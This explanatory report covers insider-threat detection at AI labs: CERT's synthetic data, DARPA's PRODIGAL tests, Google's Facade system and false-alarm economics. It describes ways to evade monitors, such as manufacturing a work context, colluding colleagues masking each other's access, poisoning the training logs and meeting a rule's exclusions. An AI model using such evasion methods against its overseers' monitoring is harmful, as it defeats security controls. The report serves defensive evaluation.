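Cain and Beadles tried several ways of combining their daily scores over six-day stretches. When they scored each stretch by its two most anomalous days, PR-AUC rose to 0.836, against about 0.13 for a random ranking. Using the three most anomalous days gave 0.768, and adding up all six did worse than either. Most of the malicious activity in the attacks in their data fell within one or two days, so every further day added mainly noise. They conclude that, on these data, a detector doesn't need an elaborate model of how an attack unfolds.

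That conclusion covers only short attacks, because the test included only campaigns that lasted more than one day and less than a week. Looking at the two worst days would probably miss a thief who takes 25 extra files a day for a month. Young and colleagues cite a CERT finding that a third of known insider cases take a month or more to develop.

A detector can also require several kinds of evidence before it confirms a case. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated organisation with eight malicious insiders, whose logs were fed to several versions of the same detection software. (SIEM, or security information and event management, software gathers security logs in one place.) The basic version wrongly accused harmless people an average of 33.7 times per run, compared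 with 0.2 for a version with this requirement. The stricter version also took longer to confirm the real cases, so it may be too slow for a lab that hopes to interrupt a copy in progress.

### An invented company

Companies rarely publish logs of real insider thefts, because the logs expose staff and secrets and few companies have caught enough thieves to test a detector. Most academic work therefore relies on the CERT data that Cain and Beadles used, whose users are all simulated.

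CERT's generator simulates a company. It sets who works for whom, who knows whom and which computers they use, and gives each employee a role, working hours and habits. It then produces each day's sign-ins, file copies, emails, web visits and portable drive use from those habits. The r4.2 release covers 1,000 employees over 501 days. Seventy of them each follow one of three scripts based on real cases. In one, a person who has never worked late or used a portable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves the company. In another, a system administrator with a grievance plants software that records a supervisor's keystrokes, then sends an alarming mass email from the supervisor's account. In the third, an employee looking for another job copies data to a portable drive before leaving.

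These data are useful because researchers know exactly which actions were malicious, and anyone can repeat their tests. Their weakness is the normal activity, which includes only what the simulation's designers programmed. If the designers left out storage migrations, conference deadlines or colleagues who open old documents out of curiosity, the detector never has to distinguish these from theft. A detector must be tested on thousands of innocent cases like Dana's change of team before its false positive rate is very informative.

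The scripts suit some methods better than others. When an employee who has never worked at night or plugged in a drive starts doing both, this changes whether those events occur at all, which is what the mask records. Some of the large gain that Cain and Beadles measured may come from this match. The logic behind the mask is sound, but how much it would help on a real company's logs is unknown.

Thieves are also far too common in the data. They make up 70 of the 1,000 staff, or 7 per cent, and Cain and Beadles raised the share further by training and testing only on people who carry out an attack at some point. They argue that a behavioural detector is meant to notice when a person departs from their own past behaviour, and that this approach tests that ability without confusing it with differences between thieves and everyone else. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't model a company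 where nobody knows in advance who the thieves are.

A detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are right, falls sharply when malicious cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 70 per cent of malicious cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 13 per cent of all cases are malicious, as in the six-day stretches, 84 per cent of its alerts are right. If 0.08 per cent are malicious, fewer than 3 per cent of the same detector's alerts are right.

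A detector trained on one organisation's real records may fail at another. Kausar and colleagues trained an email classifier on messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, but it didn't transfer to emails about running buildings and equipment. It did well after further training on examples of the new kind. The new emails were synthetic, so the experiment shows only that a classifier can fail when subject and style change.

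### Simulated thieves among real employees

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a more demanding kind of test. An undisclosed company supplied anonymised activity records for about 5,500 employees. Monitoring software on their computers recorded sign-ins, file operations, emails, instant messages, printing and web visits, roughly 1,000 events per person per working day. The normal activity was real, so it reflected the company's deadlines, job changes and odd habits.

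A separate team led by CERT simulated the attacks. They wrote plots based on known cases, chose real employees whose behaviour suited the roles, and added invented events to those employees' logs. The developers of the detection system, PRODIGAL, learned which people and days were involved only after submitting their scores. Goldberg, Young and colleagues report the results in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, which covers 16 months between September 2012 and February 2014 and 54 attacks based on 28 plots.

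In the first two months, Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments with different algorithms, measures and comparison groups. The table covers three of their detectors for September 2012, when 98 user-days contained attack activity. Each detector ranked the month's user-days from most to least suspicious.

| Detector | AUC | Attack days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
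| Odd combinations, each measure ranked against the person's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Odd combinations, each measure ranked against everyone on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Pattern of a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal files | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

An analyst team that can examine 500 user-days a month, about 25 per working day, would have found 43 attack days using the ringleader detector, which had the lowest AUC, and three using the detector with the highest. AUC averages over the whole ranking, including days ranked too low for analysts to examine. The ringleader detector ignored days that didn't fit its pattern, which greatly lowered its AUC but kept many ordinary days out of the top of its list. Its success was also partly luck, because that month's main plot was three employees stealing files to start their own company, and the detector's designers had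 imagined something similar.

A detector built for one attack can fail badly on a similar one. In June 2013 the attackers inserted three versions of a theft by screenshot. Goldberg and colleagues' detector for stolen intellectual property scored an AUC of 0.98 on one version and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on each of the other two.

No single method stayed the best for long. Among about 40 detectors, isolation forests performed best in three of the 16 months and other methods in the rest. A lab couldn't know in advance which to trust, so the PRODIGAL developers combined them. Their procedure took the most unusual 1 per cent of user-days from every detector as a rough consensus and began with the detector whose scores were closest to it. It then tried the others in turn, starting with the one least like the combination so far, and kept each one that didn't move the average score further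 from the consensus.

The combination's monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. In most months it came within about 5 per cent of the best detector, usually without including it. Nobody could have identified that detector until the answers were available. In May 2013 the combination scored 0.85 against the best detector's 0.97, but that detector averaged only 85 per cent of the combination's score over the whole period. Judged by AUC, the combination also beat the detectors written for particular plots in most comparisons.

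The combination's worst month was November 2012, which contained two cases of masquerading, the plot most like a compromised account. The other two plots that month also appeared in December, when it scored 0.86. This is only one month of evidence, but it suggests that a person acting under someone else's name was harder to find than most of the insiders.

The most encouraging results concern first leads, meaning the highest-ranked day from each plot. In October 2012 the attackers ran two copies of the start-up plot, each with three employees. The invented events made up about 0.5% of each plotter's activity that month, and the plotters hardly wrote to one another. Young and colleagues report that the best detector ranked the first lead from one copy 17th and the first lead from the other 13th, out of about 150,000 user-days. A surge in file activity, spread over the three plotters and five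 consecutive days, exposed them. In April 2013 a day from a different plot, in which two people communicated mainly through email and text messages, ranked first overall.

An analyst working down such a list at about five minutes per user-day would have reached one of the plotters within an hour or two. They would then have had to find the accomplices and the remaining attack days, a step the tests didn't measure. Even the October detector, with an AUC of 0.98, ranked the average attack day below about 3,000 harmless ones.

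These tests have limits that matter to a lab. The developers assumed all the real activity was innocent because thefts are rare, but nobody had checked, so some alarms counted as false may have been real misconduct. Goldberg and colleagues say they can measure only how well the system found the inserted attacks, not its true precision, recall or false alarm rate. Each inserted attack had to fit within a calendar month. The tests also covered employees using office computers a decade ago, with no training clusters, model checkpoints or software agents.

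PRODIGAL also searched for attacks after the fact. Loading a month of data, computing the measures and running the detectors took up to 20 days on a server with 40 processors. The developers built another version that scored activity weekly, which would produce leads sooner, but still days after a fast thief had finished copying.

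## How does Google's Facade find rogue access, and how well did it do?

PRODIGAL ranked whole days of activity after the month had ended, but Google wanted a detector that could pick out a single access, because a thief may need only one document, such as the plans for a new chip. Its engineers built Facade, short for "fast and accurate contextual anomaly detection", which the company says it has used since 2018 as its last line of defence against insiders. Facade also looks for outsiders using an employee's account.

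*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), released in December 2024, describes the system and a test in which employees posed as thieves. A revised version (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, keeps the main test results and adds several limitations. In both versions, the engineers report that Facade exposed several high-profile malicious events that no one had suspected, all within weeks of its launch. They don't say how many and give few details, so the staged test is the best evidence of the system's accuracy.

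### A person and a file as two vectors

Facade reads logs of access to documents and other cloud files, queries to tables in the company's data store, and requests to internal websites and services. Google needed several years to make all these logs available to Facade. The system extracts who accessed what and when from each record, then describes the resource and the person separately.

Facade describes a resource by listing the people who have opened it before, weighted by how often they did so. If Ana has opened a design document six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Facade ignores what the document contains and whether someone viewed, ran or shared it. It can handle a new document as long as it recognizes some of the people who have opened the document.

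The description of a person, which the engineers call the context, is mainly a list of close colleagues. Facade finds them in four ways:

- People who attend the same meetings count as colleagues, and a meeting of two counts for more than a meeting of fifty. Facade skips meetings marked private.
- People who review each other's code count more if they do so often or did so recently.
- People with the same manager count fully, and people who share only a manager's manager count half.
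- People in the same cost centre, an accounting unit that roughly matches a business area, all count equally.

The context also includes the person's job type and approximate length of service. Facade updates this context daily and doesn't use the person's name, so it needs no retraining when people join or change teams. Dana, the invented researcher who opened 150 of another group's documents a week before joining that group, would look less unusual if she had already started going to its meetings.

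Neural networks then turn each description into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. One network handles people, and each kind of resource has its own. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the person's arrow and the resource's arrow, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Because Facade allows no negative numbers in its vectors, the score runs from 0 for arrows that point the same way to 1 for arrows at right angles.

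For example, suppose each vector had only two numbers, and an engineer's was (0.96, 0.28). A design document at (0.8, 0.6) would score 1 − (0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6), or about 0.06. A payroll table at (0, 1) would score 0.72.

Recommendation systems use the same arrangement to match a person's search with videos they might like, while Facade looks for the worst matches.

### Training without any thieves

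Google has very few examples of theft to train a network on. Even a good collection might not help much, because the next thief will probably be a different person who wants different files. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore train on a year of ordinary logs, which they assume to be almost entirely harmless, and make the bad examples themselves.

Suppose the logs show that Alice opened a budget and Bob opened a chip drawing. Swapping these real pairs gives two made-up ones, Alice with the drawing and Bob with the budget. Training uses ten made-up pairs for every real one and adjusts the networks until made-up pairs tend to score higher than real ones. Senator and colleagues similarly scrambled the measures of real user-days, but Facade scrambles who opened what.

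Some of the made-up pairs will be plausible. If Alice and Bob do the same job on the same team, either of them might open the drawing, but training still labels that pair as suspicious. Kantchelian and colleagues prove a theorem which implies that, with enough data, these mistakes don't matter.

Let *a* stand for opening a particular resource and *c* for a particular context. In the real logs the two occur together with probability P(a, c). If someone shuffles people and resources at random, they occur together with probability P(a) × P(c). The ratio of these two probabilities is called the lift:

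lift = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c)) = P(a | c) / P(a)

In the last form, P(a | c) is the share of events in that context that open the resource, and P(a) is the share among all events. If a folder accounts for 0.1 per cent of everything people open at the company but 20 per cent of what one team opens, its lift for that team is 0.20 / 0.001 = 200. For a department where the folder makes up 0.001 per cent of events, the lift is 0.01. Under the theorem, an ideally trained model's scores rank events by lift, with the lowest lift the most suspicious, so opening the folder ranks as much more suspicious for someone in the department than for someone on the team.

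A file isn't suspicious merely because it is rarely opened. Suppose a file accounts for one event in ten million, and everyone who opens it belongs to a team that produces a thousandth of the company's events. The file then makes up one in ten thousand of the team's events, so its lift is 1,000, higher than the busy folder's. Similarly, people with unusual jobs score highly only if they open things that their colleagues don't, not because they have few close colleagues.

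The proof is short. During training, the networks incur a penalty whenever a real pair scores high or a made-up pair scores low. If a given pair has score *x*, the expected penalty is

P(a, c) × ℓ(−x) + P(a) × P(c) × ℓ(x)

where ℓ is a smooth, convex function that falls as its input rises. Raising *x* makes the first term worse and the second better, so the best score is the one at which the two effects balance. The more often a pair occurs in real life, compared with chance, the lower that score is. With the common choice ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^−t), and as many made-up pairs as real ones, the best score is exactly −ln(lift). That gives −5.3 for a lift of 200, 0 for a lift of 1 and 4.6 for a lift of 0.01. Using ten made-up pairs for each real one adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Plausible made-up pairs do no harm because the P(a) × P(c) term already allows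 for them.

The theorem assumes a fixed list of resources and contexts, unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to give every pair its own score, none of which Facade has. Facade also uses a different penalty, which directly compares the scores of real and made-up pairs, although Kantchelian and colleagues say that a similar result holds for smooth penalties of this type. The theorem therefore describes the goal of the training, but only testing can show how close Facade gets to it.

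Training can also go wrong in a way the theorem doesn't cover. If the description of a web request included a cookie that identifies the user, the networks could tell real pairs from made-up ones by checking whether the cookie belonged to the person, without learning whether the request was odd. Every real access, including a thief's, would then look normal. Kantchelian and colleagues call this shortcut learning. They guard against it by leaving identifying details and times out of the descriptions, and by testing each candidate model on data from a later period and on people and files left out of the training data.

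If people from every team open a project's documents at about the same rate, the lift is close to 1 for every team. Google filters out any resource that more than 2,000 people open in a day, because such resources are of little security interest.

### From odd events to suspicious people

Google's people and their programs carry out about ten trillion logged actions a year. Facade keeps one record per person and resource for each two-hour period, which cuts the total to about ten billion. At that scale even rare scoring errors produce many false alarms, so Facade takes two more steps before an analyst sees anything.

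The first step discards odd events that similar colleagues share. If six engineers on one team all open another group's tickets on the same afternoon, they are probably helping with something. Facade removes an event if enough other people with similar contexts have opened similar resources at about the same time, judging similarity by the distances between vectors. The engineers tuned this threshold to one other person. In their test, filtering this way made no noticeable difference for documents, but it nearly halved the number of table queries analysts would have to examine before finding an attack. For requests to websites and services, it cut the lowest false positive rates by a factor of more than 20.

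Kantchelian and colleagues consider the filter safe because they assume an attacker will find it much harder to control several people than one. But if one similar colleague is enough to hide an event, two insiders on the same team could hide each other's access by opening the same files together. The PRODIGAL tests included a plot of this kind by three employees.

The second step combines each person's remaining odd events from the past seven days into one score. Facade groups the events into clusters of similar resources and adds up the highest score from each cluster. For example, an account might have opened three chip documents that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, a payroll table that scores 0.7 and a report on an unpublished security flaw that scores 0.6. The chip documents form one cluster, so the total is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. Another person might click once on an unfamiliar internal site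 that then makes 200 automatic requests, each scoring 0.5. Adding them all would give 100, but Facade counts the cluster once and gives 0.5.

A thief can't lower this total by doing a lot of ordinary work, as they could if Facade took an average. But the total reflects how many different odd things a person has done, so the fiftieth chip document adds nothing if it resembles the first. A lab would still need volume limits to notice how much someone took.

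The engineers had no real thieves to tune these steps on, so they simulated 100. For each one, they picked two employees at random and inserted up to 33 actions of each type from one person's history into the other's. The settings therefore favour catching people whose actions fit someone else's work.

### Fifteen employees posing as thieves

Google then tested the system on fifteen volunteers, who spent two weeks, under supervision, trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal area of work. All were full-time employees who were interested in cybersecurity and knew Google's internal tools, and most were software engineers. Each chose a profile from a playbook with four targets. Up to four people pursued the same target, and they could work together. The playbook gave them goals but didn't specify files or methods, so they had to work out where to look. They used their own accounts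 and were told not to take any data out of the company.

Afterwards, investigators went through the volunteers' reports and picked out 980 matching events in the logs. They left out the volunteers' regular work and anything only loosely related to the attack.

| Target | All events | Websites and services | Documents | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 325 | 260 | 60 | 5 |
| Hardware product | 307 | 176 | 123 | 8 |
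| Security research | 180 | 123 | 54 | 3 |
| Media-sharing platform | 168 | 127 | 21 | 20 |
| All four targets | 980 | 686 | 258 | 36 |

The AI research volunteers looked for documentation on current and planned projects, unpublished papers, source code and model weights, so their part of the exercise was the closest to the problem an AI lab faces. It produced the most events of the four parts.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained Facade on a year of logs that ended 90 days before the exercise. They then ranked the company's events during the exercise and counted how many attack events analysts would find if they examined only the top of the list. In a second test, they ranked people each day. Both tests assume that analysts recognise every attack they look at. The daily event workloads below are approximate because they are calculated from a rounded figure of ten billion events a year.

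| What analysts examine | Daily work | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 events in a million | 80 events | The highest-ranked attack event |
| Top 1 event in 100,000 | 270 events | Four attack events, all from the hardware scenario |
| Top 1 event in 10,000 | 2,700 events | Nearly 10 per cent of the hardware events, and at least one event in three of the four scenarios |
| Ten highest-ranked people not reviewed in the past week | 10 people | Three or four of the 15 volunteers |

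The headline figure of 0.0003 per cent for single events comes from the first row. At that rate, Facade finds one of the 980 attack events. At a rate of one event in 100,000, it finds four, or 0.4 per cent. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this is enough, since one discovery starts an investigation that can uncover the others. They add that many of the low-scoring events were innocuous steps, such as looking up a member of the target team in the company directory, which an analyst couldn't have recognised as part of an attack either.

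The argument is reasonable, but it rests on only four events, all from the hardware scenario. That scenario had at most four participants, so the result at that setting may depend a good deal on how one small group acted. The engineers don't state a recall figure in the text for the AI research scenario, and they don't name the scenario that analysts would have missed at one event in 10,000.

There is some reason to expect AI research to be harder, because four-fifths of its events were requests to websites and services, a larger share than in any other scenario. Kantchelian and colleagues find that Facade does worse on these than on documents and tables, and suspect this is because of how it identifies them. A document has a unique identifier, but Facade usually identifies a website only by its address, and an internal service only by its name and the type of request.

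The engineers judged that reviewing single events was too much work to do routinely, because analysts would have to look at thousands a day to catch most of the scenarios. Reviewing people worked much better. Ranking people by their highest, average or total event score each took orders of magnitude more reviews than the clustering method to find as many attackers. Skipping anyone reviewed in the past seven days also helped at every level of effort, because the same people tend to stay near the top of the list from one day to the next.

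### Old models and poisoned training data

Kantchelian and colleagues also varied the training to see what would break the system. They trained each variant five times and reported the average and the range.

| Change to the training | Effect on finding the attack events |
|---|---|
| Data ending a full year before the exercise | Little change at the lowest false positive rates |
| 5 per cent of the made-up pairs are really ordinary events | Slightly better, with the top attack event ranked above all but one event in a million |
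| 1 per cent or more of the "ordinary" events are random mismatches | Clearly worse |
| The volunteers' attack events added one to four times, labelled harmless | Some still found at 1 event in 100,000 |
| The same events added 16 times | Some still found at 1 event in 10,000 |
| The same events added 256 times or more | Worse than a random ranking |

The most important result for everyday use is that a model trained on year-old data did about as well as a fresh one, even though Google reorganises teams and starts and cancels projects all the time. This is plausible because the networks learn how groups of colleagues relate to the things they open, and Facade supplies the current colleagues and readers each day.

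The last three rows concern a thief whose earlier behaviour is already in the logs. A handful of past intrusions does little harm to detection, but if someone has been reading another team's files for a long time, the model could gradually learn that this is normal. Even without retraining, each visit to a file makes the next one look more ordinary, because the visitor now appears in the file's list of previous readers. The first visit still gets a high score.

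These experiments use the same 15 volunteers, so the five training runs show how much the results vary with randomness in training, but not how much they would vary with other attackers.

### What the low false positive rates leave out

Facade's claimed false positive rate of under 0.01 per cent for detecting attackers amounts to reviewing ten people a day out of more than 100,000, and it does not count the 11 or 12 volunteers whom analysts would have missed. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version, where they say low recall is necessary to keep the number of alerts manageable.

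At ten reviews a day, analysts would have done 140 reviews over the two weeks and caught three or four of the 15 people attacking at once, or about one attacker per 40 reviews. If there had been only one attacker, the same 140 reviews would have given them roughly a one in four chance of catching that person.

The test also favoured Facade because the playbook sent the volunteers outside their normal work, which is the behaviour Facade measures. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade is unsuitable for detecting a rogue employee who opens sensitive files relevant to their own job, and that Google relies on other defences for such cases. This is a serious gap for an AI lab, since the people best placed to steal the weights or a new training method are often the ones who work on them.

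Nobody in the exercise moved data out, so it tested only whether Facade could find people looking for secrets. Moving data out would probably not have changed the scores much, because Facade doesn't distinguish reading a file from sharing it. A lab would have to look for the upload in its network records.

The assumption that analysts recognise an attack on sight probably makes the results look better than they would be in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues concede that even a few highly anomalous actions can be hard to interpret, because a security analyst in a large company often knows little about the person's daily work. They say that how best to explain an alert is an open question.

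Model weights pose extra problems for Facade. If it knows a storage service only by its name and the type of request, reading an unreleased checkpoint looks the same as reading any other file through that service. Researchers constantly type commands directly into machines, and these commands often have no obvious resource to identify. Facade also drops the first access to a new resource because the resource has no history yet. In Dana's invented week, the intruder copied the checkpoint to a temporary folder, and from then on Dana's own account would have been the copy's only known reader. Facade would therefore have had to catch the first read of the original. That read came from a job, and if the job ran under a shared service account, Facade couldn't have scored it in the normal way, because a service account has no meetings, code reviews or manager. The 2026 version lists AI agents as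 a gap for the same reason.

Someone who knew how the system works could also try to change their own context by scheduling meetings with the target team or reviewing its code, which would move their vector closer to that team's files. Kantchelian and colleagues expect this to be risky for the thief, because coworkers can see the invitations and may ask about them. Their reasoning is sensible, but they didn't test it.

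Google built Facade, recruited the volunteers, picked out the attack events and reported the results. Nobody outside can repeat the test, because Google has not released the logs, which would reveal how many people it assigns to which projects, or the trained model, which contains employees' usernames. But Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025), in *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, announced an open-source version at Black Hat, a security conference. It includes the model's code and an example of the code that prepares its inputs.

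Trying Facade requires logs with named resources and a record of who works with whom. In the 2026 version, the engineers still had no other system to compare it with and no suitable public data, since the ordinary activity in the CERT data is too predictable. Newer public data are also synthetic. In the *OrgForge-IT* benchmark (2026), for example, a simulation program decides what happens in a company and language models write only the text of its messages and documents. This keeps the records consistent with one another, but the working relationships Facade depends on are still invented. A lab could learn more by using the released code to train Facade on its own logs and repeating Google's exercise, with some of the volunteers stealing from their own projects.

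## How many false alarms can a lab afford?

A lab that trains a detector on its own logs gets a ranked list of people or events and has to decide how far down the list its analysts should go. Going further finds more thieves, if there are any, but also flags many more innocent people. The number of extra false alarms depends mainly on how rare theft is.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Let b be the base rate, the share of all user-days that contain part of a theft. Let R be recall and F the false positive rate. Out of N user-days, b × N are malicious, and the detector flags R × b × N of them. It also flags F × (1 − b) × N of the harmless ones. Precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

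precision = R·b / (R·b + F·(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The same relation is easier to use as odds:

odds that an alert is real = (R / F) × b / (1 − b)

The ratio R / F measures how strongly an alert counts as evidence of theft. If a detector flags half of the malicious days and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, an alert multiplies the odds of theft by 50. That is good evidence, but theft can still be very unlikely after an alert if it was rare enough to begin with.

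The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the starting odds. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the idea to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it.

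He then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. If a detector catches all 20 malicious records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. Cutting recall to 70 per cent lowers that share to 58 per cent, while raising the false positive rate tenfold instead lowers it to 17 per cent. This is why Axelsson considers the false positive rate the limiting factor.

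He chose these figures as reasonable guesses and compared them with the few published tests he could find. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature detectors came close to his target. Those results are now more than 25 years old. He also conceded that his example fits quick attacks better than an impostor using a stolen account, who would probably leave traces in many more records.

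### A lab with 3,000 users

A hypothetical lab with 3,000 users has about 1.1 million user-days a year. Ten of those user-days contain part of a theft, so one picked at random has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being malicious. The detector flags five of the ten. The table is based on an analyst needing half an hour per alert to read the logs, look up the person's projects and perhaps write to a manager.

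| False positive rate | False alarms a year | Real alerts a year | Precision | Analyst hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | about 11,000 | 5 | 0.05 per cent | 5,500 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1,100 | 5 | 0.5 per cent | 550 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 110 | 5 | 4 per cent | 57 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, three full-time analysts would close about 30 alerts a day and see a real one about every ten weeks. At 0.01 per cent, one analyst would get two alerts a week, and about one in 23 would be real. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could raise only five false alarms a year, a rate of about one in 220,000. When analysts in Google's test of Facade reviewed about 0.01 per cent of staff each day, they found three or four of the 15 volunteers.

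The detector would score very well on accuracy, the measure people usually ask about, but so would a program that never raised an alert, because it would be right about more than 99.99 per cent of user-days.

Ten malicious days is a guess, and probably too high for most labs in most years. With one malicious day instead of ten, precision at the 0.01 per cent false-alarm rate falls from 4 per cent to under half a per cent. In a year without theft, every alert is false however good the detector is, and analysts cannot know that they are in such a year.

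Counting by user-day also makes the detector look somewhat worse than it is, because the lab needs only one lead per theft. If the ten days belong to two thefts of five days each, and the detector's successes are independent, then for each theft it has a 97 per cent chance of flagging at least one day. But the successes are unlikely to be independent, because a thief whose copying looks ordinary on Monday will probably look ordinary on Tuesday too. If the detector always flagged either all of a theft's days or none of them, the chance would be only 50 per cent.

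To raise recall, the lab has to lower the score at which the detector raises an alert, which also flags more harmless days. The next table shows how false positives increase with recall, under the simple assumption that the scores of harmless and malicious days follow bell curves of the same width, with the malicious curve centred on a higher score. The lab starts at 50 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent.

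| Recall | False positive rate | False alarms a year | Analyst hours a year | Extra false alarms for each further malicious day found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 110 | 57 | |
| 70 per cent | 0.07 per cent | 770 | 390 | 330 |
| 80 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 2,200 | 1,100 | 1,430 |
| 90 per cent | 0.74 per cent | 8,100 | 4,050 | 5,900 |

Real scores don't follow bell curves, so a lab's own figures would differ, but the diminishing gains from allowing more false alarms don't depend on that shape. Axelsson points out that if a detector's recall ever grew faster as false alarms increased, the lab could do better by switching at random between a stricter and a looser threshold. With well-chosen thresholds, recall therefore never grows faster as false alarms increase.

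It is hard to say whether the last step is worth taking. At $100 an hour, checking the 5,900 extra alarms would cost about $300,000 a year. The computing power to train a leading model can cost hundreds of times as much, so a lab that expected the extra checks to stop even one theft of such a model could easily justify the expense. But this holds only if an analyst who has dismissed hundreds of alerts in a row will still recognise a real one, and it leaves out the effect of thousands of needless investigations on the staff under suspicion.

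### What false alarms do to analysts

Axelsson had no experiments on security analysts to draw on, so he used research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took this research to suggest that most operators would lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. He also repeats the old security lore that a burglar should try an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

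For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming. The 99 per cent in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of their own work. Survey estimates of the share of real threats among investigated alerts varied widely. One respondent said one in 100, while another said 50 in 200.

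The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two problems. Sometimes a tool raises an alarm when nothing relevant has happened. Much more often, according to the analysts, the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect, but the activity has a legitimate business reason. They call this a benign trigger. One company's customers set off a warning of a database attack whenever they bought a certain kind of table, because the product's name matched a database command. The analysts couldn't switch the warning off, since a real attack would contain the same words.

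Nearly all the false alarms from a behavioural detector are likely to be benign triggers, such as when Dana, the invented researcher, opened 150 documents before she changed teams. An analyst needs context to dismiss them quickly, and several interviewees complained that they lacked it. At one centre, the team spent time investigating strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

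Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mostly in security companies, so their numbers can't be taken as typical. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem. The distinction between the two kinds of alarm may explain part of the disagreement, because an analyst who counts only alarms about nothing as false positives will report far fewer of them.

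The best-known case of an ignored alert comes from the American retailer Target. Months before thieves stole its customers' card data in 2013, the company installed a $1.6 million malware detector. The tool flagged the thieves' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security centre in Minneapolis, where staff did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff there may have distrusted the new tool. Target had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files, a common precaution among teams that expect false alarms.

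More recently, Yang and colleagues counted the alerts at one working security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, as cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026). About 0.01 per cent were true attacks, 27 per cent were attempts that failed, and 49 per cent were legitimate activity that matched a rule. Even on the quietest day, reviewing the alerts at one minute each would have taken 400 hours.

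Analysts also misjudge some of the alerts they examine. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their workplace and asked which ones pointed to a true problem. The employees were right in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. The figure is rough because only 12 people took part, and it doesn't separate mistakes about real alarms from mistakes about false ones. If analysts in the invented lab dismissed 17 per cent of the real alerts, recall would drop from 50 to about 42 per cent before anyone opened an investigation. The missing justifications matter too, because a colleague can't check an unexplained decision, and a manager can hardly confront an employee on the basis of it.

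### Exclusions that nobody removes

Analysts who receive too many alerts from a rule usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alert. If a backup program sets off the rule every night, they exclude the backup program. This takes minutes, and the rule still works for everything else. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to these exclusions afterwards.

Companies don't publish their detection rules because doing so would show attackers what the companies can and can't see. So the two researchers studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that security staff from many organisations contribute to and many others copy from. Each rule describes a pattern in a single log record, such as a program reading the part of memory that holds passwords. Over the nine years of the collection's history, 2,355 of its 4,204 rules had at least one change to what they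 detect, and there were 8,234 such changes in total.

The researchers wrote a program that compares each version of a rule with the previous one. It records a suppression if the list of excluded conditions has grown while the rule's coverage has not. It found 1,642 suppressions and 304 withdrawals. Among the 559 rules whose exclusions had ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 87 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. Three-quarters of the removals came within the first year, and almost none came after two years.

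One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for handling backup snapshots, which backup software does routinely and ransomware does just before encrypting a victim's files. Of the 27 exclusions added to the rule, 24 remain, and the other three were only rewritten in a slightly different form. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded everything in the standard Windows folders for installed programs and asked users in a comment to replace this with the exact applications they need. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and every organisation that copies the rule also copies that exclusion unless someone follows the comment.

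Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt a review. They didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. Some exclusions narrowed the only rule in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. If analysts reviewed exclusions according to risk, they should have removed these sooner, but these lasted about as long as the rest.

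An exclusion weakens detection more if an attacker can meet its condition. Of 5,336 entries that name a file or folder, 64 per cent would cover an attacker with no special privileges who picks the right file name. Another 33 per cent would require the attacker to gain control of a protected folder first.

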